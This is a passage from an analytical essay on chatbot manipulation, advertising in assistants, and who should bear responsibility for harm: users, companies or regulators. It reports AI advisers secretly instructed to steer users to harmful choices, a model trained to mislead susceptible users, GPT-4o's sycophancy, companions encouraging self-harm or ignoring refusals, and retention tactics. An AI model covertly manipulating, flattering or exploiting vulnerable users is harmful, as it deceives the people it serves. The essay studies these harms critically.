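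Each problem had four options, only one of them good. In the shopping problems, the good option met the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The bad ones were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, a product that had too many features and cost too much, and a product with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated all four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

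The researchers instructed a neutral adviser to act in the user's interest. They gave a second adviser a hidden objective that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one. A third adviser had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

People switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of shopping decisions with the neutral adviser, 61.4% with the second adviser and 59.6% with the third. In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The hidden objective also made people less likely to switch to the best product. They did so in 31.7% of shopping decisions with the neutral adviser, compared with about 5% with the other two.

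The list of tactics made no measurable difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues infer that a business could manipulate people through a chatbot without expertise in psychology. That is plausible, but the second adviser was given each person's personality traits and told to consider the weaknesses that go with them, so the experiment doesn't show that a mild commercial preference would have the same effect.

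In the shopping problems, 86.8% of people who used the second adviser found it helpful despite its manipulation, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In general feedback, 13.2% of the second adviser's users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose adviser had the list of tactics. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

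These choices had no real consequences, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would with their own money. But the researchers also excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate. The results are most useful as evidence that people can follow a harmful recommendation and still like the adviser.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

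In January, before the first tests, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT's advertisements would stay out of the model's answers. If the product works that way, it is closest to the e-book chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, a design that barely changed what people chose.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly since the first American tests in February. When the company opened a self-service platform for advertisers in May, it was aiming for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In September it also let in Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's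 *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported totals of more than 100,000 advertisers, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for access. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and advertisements help fund the free version and Go, a cheaper subscription that launched in the United States at $8 a month. The company also argues that advertisements in a chat can be unusually relevant and that they help small businesses find customers. These are real benefits, especially for people who can't afford the more expensive plans.

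Besides labelling advertisements and keeping conversations from advertisers, OpenAI said that during the test it would show no advertisements to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and they can avoid advertisements by paying for a plan without them or by accepting fewer daily messages on the free plan. The company also says it doesn't train or tune ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend in it, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

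Critics doubt that anyone outside OpenAI can check its promise about its answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't tell whether answers are slightly biased towards a product because they can't inspect the model's training. This is a fair point about verification, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI biases its answers.

OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This suggests users tolerate the advertisements, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are independent, since most participants in Sabour and colleagues' study thought well of an adviser that was working against them.

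According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the system that selects advertisements uses its own language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI reports that in most campaigns advertisers now bid for clicks or for results such as purchases. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to show each advertisement when the user is most likely to act on it, even if the answer above it stays neutral.

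### Rival assistants and sponsored agents

By November 2025, Google was also testing advertisements in its chatbot's responses, according to the Center for Humane Technology. Elon Musk had announced them for Grok, the chatbot on X, and argued that when a user is trying to solve a problem, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal at that point". A paid solution could be convenient then, but users could easily mistake it for the chatbot's own answer.

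Retailers have less need for advertisements in their shopping assistants because they are both the seller and the operator. Amazon, with its assistant Rufus, and Walmart, with Sparky, could use the system prompt to favour their most profitable products, much as the lender could favour its loan.

OpenAI has begun to give advertisers a similar role. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, it announced a September 2026 test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement in ChatGPT talk to an agent that the business sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an apparent early version that could answer questions, recommend products and collect potential customers' details.

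A sponsored agent is more open than a hidden instruction, because people choose to click and can see which business they are dealing with. Many will treat it like a salesperson in a shop. But it also moves the advertiser from a box below the conversation into the conversation. The closest comparison in the e-book experiment is the chatbot with the warning and the labels. Its users also knew about the sponsorship, and they still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time.

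## The case for leaving responsibility with users

People who click on a sponsored agent know that a business is paying for the conversation, and many writers would say that these users are responsible for what they do next. Civil-liberties groups, free-market think tanks and conservatives who stress parental authority have all defended versions of this view. They have had many bills to respond to. American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

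Their case rests on five premises:

1. Adults are entitled to decide what they read, whom they talk to and what influences them, even when they decide badly.
2. Most people who use chatbots benefit from them.
3. Serious harm falls on a small number of vulnerable people, or comes from people who use a chatbot for something its maker prohibits.
4. Users know their own circumstances, and parents know their children's, better than a legislature or a company can.
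5. Restrictions that apply to everyone have costs for everyone, including people who need no protection.

If all five premises are true, governments should make sure people have information and controls, deal with specific documented dangers, punish those who use chatbots to hurt others, and leave the rest to users. Few defenders of this view state every premise, and most accept some regulation.

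### The freedom to err

*The case for treating adults as adults*, an essay by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, responds to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused delusions and emotional trauma in adults. FIRE calls these cases tragic but warns that if the lawsuits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users, and will end up treating every adult as if they were on suicide watch. It argues that adulthood presumes a capacity for judgement, "including the freedom to err".

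FIRE regards a chatbot as a tool for expression, like the printing press or the telegraph, because a person decides what to ask, which replies to keep and what to do with them. It adds that American courts have traditionally not held speakers liable for psychological harm their words cause to willing listeners, even when it was foreseeable. A government that could punish such effects would soon be deciding which ideas are too dangerous to hear. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) similarly argues that if the law did not treat a chatbot's output as free expression, the government could dictate what chatbots say.

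FIRE also recalls Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about an alien invasion, which drew hundreds of complaints to the Federal Communications Commission but caused none of the predicted disasters. The story is a fair warning against panic, but a chatbot can respond to one person's fears for months, while Welles's broadcast was the same for every listener.

OpenAI's chief executive has a similar principle for ChatGPT, which Altman (2025) gave in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* as "Treat our adult users like adults", a phrase the company uses internally. For example, ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. A month later he defended a plan to allow erotica by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff,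 advisers and investors, according to *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026). Free-speech law limits what governments can do but did not stop the company from changing its mind, so keeping the government out of these decisions doesn't put users in charge of them.

The argument from autonomy also assumes that people can see what is influencing them. A borrower can agree to chat with her lender's assistant without agreeing to a hidden instruction to sell her a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines consent.

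Some defenders of user responsibility would make the influence visible. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls for a law requiring labels on paid content in chatbot replies, like those on search results and influencers' posts. The digital-rights group EFF points out that regulators can already act against deceptive AI products. Defenders also argue that only deception invalidates consent, so someone who knowingly enjoys a flattering AI companion has still chosen it.

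A third reply is that critics exaggerate how easily people are swayed. The encyclopedia cites Michael Phillips, who made this argument about advertising in 1997 with a large body of evidence. But his evidence predates chatbots. In the e-book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them.

The first two replies are reasonable, but they give up part of the original position. If consent depends on information that only the company has, somebody must make the company provide it. Autonomy is a good reason to let adults have a companion that flatters them when they want one, but it doesn't justify letting a lender hide the instructions it gives its AI system.

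### Many users and a few casualties

According to the Virginia report, about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots. Huddleston and Gardner, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in February 2026, argue that a ban would take away benefits that many of these people could not easily replace. Chatbots are available at night, when therapists are not, and they cost far less. Some autistic people use them to work out how to handle an argument with a roommate, and some people with poor eyesight use them to describe their surroundings. Huddleston and Gardner also mention 30 users of the companion app Replika who credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide, but acknowledge that these anecdotes don't show whether chatbots are good or bad overall.

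The usage figures don't show that chatbots are good for users either, since people also use products that are bad for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on the psychological and social effects of AI companions as mixed, and says they seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how it is used. This supports Ambrose's objection to comparing chatbots with cigarettes, which harm children whatever the brand. But if the design matters, companies control part of the risk, and the vulnerability of a few users cannot explain all of it.

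Protecting those few can make the product worse for everyone else. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* recounts Altman's complaint that restrictions meant for people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. The obvious solution is to apply the protections only to vulnerable users.

People's vulnerability changes over time. A woman whose rent is due on Friday may be easy to frighten this week but capable of judging a loan next month. The same goes for someone who has just lost a parent or hasn't slept for three days. Few people would switch on a protective setting before a crisis they did not expect.

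A company could instead adjust the chatbot when a conversation suggests that someone is in trouble. Altman said that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). This would spare most adults a blanket restriction, but it would make the company responsible for protecting users. It also relies on the model's ability to recognise susceptible people. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, that same ability allowed a model to mislead 2% of its users while giving the rest sound advice.

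### What parents know and can control

Ambrose's report gives the most detailed programme for leaving decisions with families. Ambrose accepts that children's suicides and other recent tragedies call for effective regulation, but argues that legislators are copying social media rules that have failed. The table sets out the report's main proposals.

| Concern | Proposal | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|
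| Children see adult material | A "child flag" that parents set once on a device | Age checks for every user, or a ban on minors |
| Children spend too long chatting | Parental controls over time and rewards | Time limits set by law |
| Chatbots flatter children | A parental setting that restricts flattery | A ban on sycophantic replies |
| Advertisers influence replies | Labels on paid content | A ban on targeted advertising |
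| Children talk about suicide | Referrals to crisis services, and clinical standards for mental-health chatbots | A broad duty to shield children from "harm" |

The child flag is the most original of these. Congress would require every operating system to offer it, and a parent could turn it on when setting up a child's phone. The phone would signal to apps and websites that its user is underage, and those with age-restricted material would have to check for the signal and block that material. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would collect no extra identity documents.

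Parental controls allow for differences between families. Ambrose argues that a feature that harms one child may help another, and that parents can usually tell which. The Washington Examiner op-ed *False GUARD* says a Senate bill to ban minors from AI companions "targets the sovereignty of the family". Another Examiner op-ed, *Trump’s AI framework is a good start*, argues that children do not grow into capable adults inside perfectly controlled systems.

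But parental authority can conflict with a teenager's privacy. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would require companies to offer parents a full record of their teenagers' conversations. EFF objects that this would force one model of parenting on every family and create an archive that would attract hackers and litigants. It notes that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book. Ambrose likes the bill's emphasis on parents but shares the worry about logs, partly because some parents do not have their children's interests at heart.

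Ambrose also concedes that some designs manipulate children, such as rewards for chatting a certain amount or a companion that turns "sad" when a child fails to log in. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals. Ambrose would rather require platforms to give parents control over such features. That seems mistaken, because if a feature works because children cannot tell that it is manipulating them, the children whose parents never open the settings will need protection most.

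Even attentive parents who know their child well can lack the information they need. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, which favours parental control, describes J.F., an autistic 15-year-old who downloaded Character.AI without his parents' knowledge. The App Store had rated it for ages 12 and up, so their existing controls let it through. When his behaviour changed, they searched his phone, cut his screen time and enlisted his therapist. They discovered only months later that he had been talking to a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and turned him against them. An accurate age rating might have helped, but parents don't set the ratings.

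OpenAI has since built more of this protection into its product. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI says it automatically moves anyone it believes to be under 18 into a version with stronger safeguards. Parents can block access at set times and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

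Elgan takes the teen version as proof that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer for adults and chooses not to. This inference is hasty, because a novelist may need violent or sexual material that a 14-year-old should not get. His point is stronger for features that no adult would ask for, and making more features optional is the obvious way to find out which those are.

### What general restrictions cost

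Age checks are the clearest example of how regulation can burden adults. The GUARD Act, the Senate bill that would ban minors from AI companions, would make people create accounts and prove their age, and would freeze existing accounts until their users had done so. An op-ed from RealClearWire (2026) argues that people who must identify themselves will hesitate to ask sensitive questions. Ambrose adds that not every adult has a government ID.

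Altman's own policy creates some of the same pressure, because a company that gives adults more freedom than teenagers has to tell them apart. He acknowledged that OpenAI might ask for ID in some cases or countries, and called this a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff". A company that protected everyone equally would not need to know anyone's age, but adults would have to accept the limits meant for children.

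Broad definitions can also catch harmless products. Ambrose complains that the original version of one Senate bill on AI companions would have covered Siri and Amazon's Echo. Bills in New York and California that target sycophancy raise a similar problem, since users may disagree about whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or fawning. Ambrose defends flattery on the grounds that people like it, citing the finding that users prefer sycophantic models even when they give bad advice.

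This is the weakest argument in the report. It cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which participants became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise after talking to a chatbot that took their side. Participants liked this, which is part of the problem. Adults may still be entitled to flattery as a matter of freedom, but that doesn't show it is good for them.

These costs are good reasons to reject total bans, universal ID checks and rules so vague that companies delete useful advice about depression or eating disorders to avoid lawsuits. They are much weaker reasons to reject rules about how companies behave. If the law barred the lender from holding back its loan offer until a customer mentioned eviction, the customer could still ask about anything, including the loan.

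### Misuse and usage policies

Companies' usage policies reflect the idea that harm comes from prohibited uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive others or to exploit their vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it holds people "accountable for inappropriate use" and may cut off those who break the rules. Some rules are quite specific. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, for instance, explains which campaign-related activities OpenAI permits and prohibits.

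Describing harm as the result of someone using a product wrongly is called the misuse framing. OpenAI has also relied on it in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager.

Leaving responsibility with users fits well when someone uses a chatbot to deceive other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts whose owners asked ChatGPT for social media comments and told it to hide any sign of Russian origin. The comments promoted a supposed research institute in Israel whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a network in Cambodia that ran a fake dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia. The people behind these schemes meant to deceive,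 their victims had agreed to nothing, and most of the Russian operation did not involve ChatGPT, so banning the accounts and blaming their owners makes sense.

The same policies can apply to businesses. If the lender built its assistant on an OpenAI model and told it to exploit frightened borrowers, the lender would be breaking the rule against exploiting vulnerabilities and would be responsible for the misuse.

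The framing fits less well when the product behaves as its maker built it to. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* restates the European ban on harmful manipulation as a list of things customers should not do with its services. Yet when GPT-4o flattered people and urged them to act impulsively in April 2025, neither they nor its other users had broken a rule. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, describes chatbots that ignored explicit refusals during role-play and left users to correct them. These users were using the product in the way it encouraged.

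Even so, companies' contracts put responsibility for such replies on the user. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for what they typed and what the model produced. None explained how users could control the output, and all allowed the company to suspend or terminate service for violations.

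Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people do not read such terms. A defender could reply that unread contracts are normal, that people can usually guess that fraud is forbidden, and that companies need written rules to expel scammers. These are fair points about fraud, but a customer who read every word still could not see the system prompt or alter the model's training. As Pandit and colleagues put it, she could only change her input and hope for the best.

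Misuse by one party also doesn't clear the others of responsibility. Pandit and colleagues mention that when people used Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, X repeated that only users are responsible for outputs. Those users deserved blame, but X had offered them a system that would carry out the request.

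## The case for holding designers and deployers responsible

X's insistence that only users are responsible for what Grok produces resembles a tactic long used in other industries. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue that businesses facing regulation present social problems as failures of individual responsibility, because people who blame themselves are less likely to demand new rules. Others argue for holding AI companies responsible based on what the companies know about their products and how easily they can change them.

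### Fixing the person or fixing the system

Chater and Loewenstein, both behavioural scientists, distinguish two ways of looking at a social problem. In the "i-frame", the cause is individual behaviour, such as eating too much or saving too little, and the remedy is to help people choose better. In the "s-frame", the cause is the rules and institutions that shape those choices. Chater and Loewenstein compare society to a game, in which i-frame policies coach the players and s-frame policies change the rules. Teaching borrowers to recognise anchoring would be an i-frame policy, while forbidding lenders from timing offers for when a borrower fears eviction would be an s-frame policy.

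Both men spent years designing nudges and similar aids, and they now think their field relied on them too much, partly because their effects were small. They cite an analysis by DellaVigna and Linos of 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" ran on 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in studies from academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

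A small effect can still be worth having if it costs little, but Chater and Loewenstein worry more that individual remedies distract from stronger ones. They describe a pattern in which an industry promotes the idea that people need help to behave responsibly, researchers design that help, and politicians welcome it as a cheap alternative to taxes and bans. The help achieves little while the industry lobbies to shape the rules. Chater and Loewenstein attribute this to incentives that almost force executives to defend their companies' interests, rather than to unusual greed.

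### The "crying Indian" advertisement

On Earth Day in 1971, an American television advertisement showed an actor in Native American costume paddling a canoe through a river full of rubbish. After he came ashore, a driver threw a paper bag out of a car, and a tear ran down the actor's cheek. The advertisement ended with the message "People start pollution. People can stop it." *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from Chater and Loewenstein's 2026 book *It's on You*, names some of the sponsors of the advertisement and of Keep America Beautiful, the group that produced it. They included two packaging makers, the American Can Corporation and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. For decades, the sponsors also fought "bottle bills", laws that give people a deposit back when they return a container.

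The plastics industry later promoted recycling in a similar way. The 2023 article cites an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, which found internal documents from the 1970s showing that the industry knew large-scale recycling would never be economically viable. Rules could achieve much more. After San Jose, California, banned plastic bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89%. Yet ten states have laws that bar their towns from adopting such bans, which Chater and Loewenstein attribute to lobbying.

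This is good evidence that companies paid for a message about personal responsibility while opposing rules that would have cost them money. It is weaker evidence that the message delayed the rules, since the lobbying might have succeeded without it. It also doesn't show that people were wrong to stop littering. Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of the nudge, dismissed the analysis as a "conspiracy theory". Chater and Loewenstein replied that scholars from Karl Marx to the Chicago school of economics have taken such conflicts of interest for granted, which seems a fair answer.

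AI companies fit the pattern only in part, because they seem more interested in choosing which rules they get than in avoiding all rules. As American states moved to regulate chatbots, technology companies tried to word the rules to exempt some of their key products, McQue reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a California ballot initiative that critics saw as a way to avoid stricter state requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. But the initiative would also have limited companies by prohibiting advertising aimed at children. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google likewise asks for a federal law that combines disclaimers for users with a ban on gamified rewards for minors.

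### When nothing malfunctions and nobody misbehaves

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticise sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, so the obvious remedies are to improve the engineering or punish the culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to add a structural perspective by examining what made that last step likely. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

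Their main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit, and better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

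The same reasoning applies to a chatbot tuned for retention. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion chatbot on a million users each. When a user tries to leave, the first version says goodbye, and the second always has "one more thing" to tell them. After a month, 400,000 people still use the first version and 410,000 the second. The product manager, whose job is to raise retention, releases the second to everyone.

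Some of the extra 10,000 people had probably been trying to stop, and the company could have predicted that a feature for delaying departures would also delay people who needed to leave. This was neither an accident nor misuse, because the software worked as designed and the users kept to the terms of service. Nobody at the company wished anyone harm. Replacing the manager would change little, because her successor would have the same target and the same rivals.

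How a harm is classified affects policy. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's plan treats one group of harms as exceptional enough for a new regulator and leaves more familiar ones largely to existing law. The harm from a chatbot that is slightly too hard to leave could easily be classed as familiar and left largely to existing law.

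However, calling a harm structural can excuse companies too easily. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that the word "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. He is right about what the word suggests, but incentives can explain a choice without excusing it. Uber's engineers still chose to switch off the brakes, and the company in the example chose retention as its target.

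### Knowledge, control and profit

Four facts about a typical chatbot company point towards making it responsible:

1. It knows more than its users about how the chatbot influences people.
2. It can test designs on millions of people, while each user sees only her own conversations.
3. It can change the design for everyone at little cost.
4. It profits when the influence works.

The argument also depends on the moral principle that whoever can best foresee and prevent a harm, and profits from the activity that causes it, should have the main duty to prevent it.

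The first two facts give companies what Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer regulator calls an information advantage. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation*, he also warned that some techniques work even on people who understand them. But companies know only what they measure, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed. A company can find out how its chatbot influences people, while an individual user cannot, which is a reason to require companies to measure this influence.

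The third fact is clearest for hidden instructions. The lender could delete a sentence from its system prompt in a minute. If a million customers each spent five minutes learning to spot the resulting sales pitch, they would spend about 83,000 hours in total, and some would still miss it. Williams and colleagues found that manipulation a model learns in training is harder to remove. The developer controls that training and the lender controls the prompt, so responsibility for a particular harm should fall on whichever company could have prevented it.

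A company that profits from an AI system may leave a problem alone when fixing it would reduce revenue, and it is fair to ask that company to pay for prevention. Profit alone doesn't prove that a system is harmful, since companies also profit from useful products.

The customer can be responsible for taking the loan while the lender is responsible for not exploiting her fear. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that she knows her own finances better than any lender. They are right, and this is a good reason to let her decide whether to borrow, but knowing her finances does not help her see how the assistant is steering her.

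### A duty of care for chatbots

In *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 30 November 2026), policy analyst Allie Maloney calls on Congress to turn this argument into law by imposing a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when they design, build and run their products. They would also have to test for such harms and publish the results. No federal law currently requires these tests specifically. If a child were harmed anyway, the family would have a clearer way to sue.

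The advantage of a duty of care is that legislators don't have to list every bad feature in advance. A ban on chatbots that beg users to stay would not cover a chatbot that says "one more thing" to keep them talking. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether the company should have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

Maloney argues that voluntary promises are too easy to drop, and notes that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. She also cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". She thinks a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens, which did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That is plausible,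 because an outside charity found them. But a company can run the right test and still decide the result is good enough, so the effect of a legal duty depends heavily on who judges what is reasonable.

The AI companion company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several families sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Maloney expects its technology to survive under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. The case shows why lawsuits alone are weak protection. They come after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay, and testing before release avoids both problems.

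Two model bills show what such duties might look like. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) would make operators "prioritize user safety over engagement and revenue optimization" and account for "foreseeable uses and misuses". Under the second requirement, a company that can predict that lonely teenagers will confide in its homework assistant could not simply say that they misused it. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would treat chatbots as products, with liability for injuries, and would require designs that guard against compulsive use and emotional dependence in minors.

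The proposed safety duties protect minors, so they would do little for the woman with the car repair. Nonnecke's *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* compares chatbots to children's toys, which the law already regulates. But companies have the same knowledge, control and profit when the user is an adult. A duty towards adults could restrict a company's methods without limiting what users may discuss or buy.

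### Whether individual and system measures compete

The journal that published Chater and Loewenstein's article printed dozens of commentaries with it. Several commentators argued that individual and system measures support each other. In *Community-engaged research is best positioned to catalyze systemic change*, Caggiano, Constantino and colleagues think that dividing measures into individual and system frames hides how people organise to change systems from below. Chater and Loewenstein agreed that both kinds of measure are necessary and regretted not saying so more clearly. They still object to individual measures that replace stronger ones.

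Experiments give this worry some support. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that telling people about a nudge towards green energy reduced their support for a carbon tax. In a field study in Japan, households asked to report their energy-saving actions were also less supportive of a carbon tax. But a wider review found that such effects on support for policy were small, and Sunstein reported that he had never seen one in government. The effect that Hagmann and colleagues found also disappeared when they told people how little the nudge would achieve. In CHIBE's *Why Fixing Systems Matters More Than Fixing People*, a 2026 interview and talk summary from a behavioural economics centre, Loewenstein concludes that researchers can keep studying nudges if they don't oversell them.

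These studies were about energy, so they are only suggestive about AI. They suggest that a company or school can teach people to use chatbots carefully without weakening support for regulation, as long as it is honest about how much the lessons help. Users who recognise manipulation can also report it, which gives regulators evidence.

Some commentators, including Michael Hallsworth, doubted that the two frames are distinct. Chater and Loewenstein answered that it depends on whose choices are in question. A ban on cigarette displays only nudges smokers, but it binds shopkeepers. California's SB 243 similarly requires companies to remind minors to take breaks and tell them that they are talking to an AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *AB 2023* (2026). The reminder works only if the child heeds it.

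| Measure | Who must act first | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson about manipulation | School, parent or user | Spot the tactic and resist it |
| Compulsory break reminder | Company | Take the break |
| Ban on gamified rewards for minors | Company | Nothing |
| Duty to test for foreseeable harm and reduce it | Company | Nothing, if the company succeeds |

A law can therefore leave most of the work to users, a complaint that critics have also made about European proposals.

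### Whether regulators know enough

Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that the biggest obstacle to changing incentives through regulation is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Chatbots make this worse because a company can rewrite a system prompt overnight. In their commentary on Chater and Loewenstein, Johnson and Dana warned that poor regulation can also do far more damage than poor nudging, which can waste resources.

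A duty of care eases this problem by making the company produce the evidence. The regulator or court then has to judge the company's tests, which is easier than designing tests for every product. The lack of evidence is also partly a result of having no rules. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* concludes that a lack of public data delayed action on social media. It recommends laws that prevent harm and narrow the information gap between companies, independent researchers and the public.

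The vagueness of "reasonable care" is still a good reason to be wary of the broad duty that Ambrose opposes. The Future of Life Institute's bill is more specific, because it lists the harms it covers and sets minimum standards. A regulator could also discourage excessive caution by counting needless refusals as failures when it reviews a company's tests.

### Whom the rules would favour

Compliance costs can protect large companies from competition. If safety tests cost $2 million a year, a company with a billion users would pay a fifth of a cent per user, while a start-up with 100,000 users would pay $20. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, safeguards would be proportionate to the risk, which could reduce the burden on harmless small products. But exempting small companies completely would be a mistake. Maloney warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and Character.AI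 was far smaller than Google or OpenAI when families brought their claims. Some loss of competition is probably unavoidable.

Large companies can also shape the rules. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the worst regulations are often those written by interests opposed to change, so the answer is better regulation. This is true but not very reassuring, because the same lobbyists will work on the next bill. The wording of these bills matters. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Hawaii's bill would require certain disclosures only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Safety advocates fear that a company could suspect that a user without an account was a child and still avoid the rule. A duty based on what a company should have foreseen would be harder to evade.

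### How closely chatbots resemble tobacco and carbon

Chater and Loewenstein's favourite success story is tobacco. The smoking rate in the United States fell from around 50% in the mid-1900s to below 15%, helped by taxes, indoor smoking bans, warning labels and lawsuits. Ambrose objects that chatbots are unlike cigarettes, which is a strong reason not to tax or ban chatbots in the same way. But design rules also apply to useful products such as cars and toys, so the objection is a weak argument against design rules for chatbots.

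A more important difference from carbon footprints is that individual caution could work much better against manipulative AI. The oil company BP promoted a calculator for personal emissions, and nearly 300,000 people completed it in 2004. But one person's restraint makes almost no difference to the climate, so leaving the problem to individuals was bound to fail. A person who closes a manipulative chatbot is free of it immediately, but they have to notice the manipulation in time, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment did not. If training could reliably change that at little cost, much of the case for putting the main duty on companies would disappear.

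## How strong AI influence is and how much harm it does

Whether people need training or some other protection depends partly on how much chatbots change them. If users can look after themselves, chatbots should have little influence in everyday use and rarely cause serious harm. The best evidence from everyday use fits this prediction, at least for politics. If companies need to take the main responsibility for protecting users, chatbots should be able to change ordinary people's minds, often without their noticing or objecting. Short experiments with paid participants mostly fit this second prediction.

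### Political persuasion in paid experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at first.

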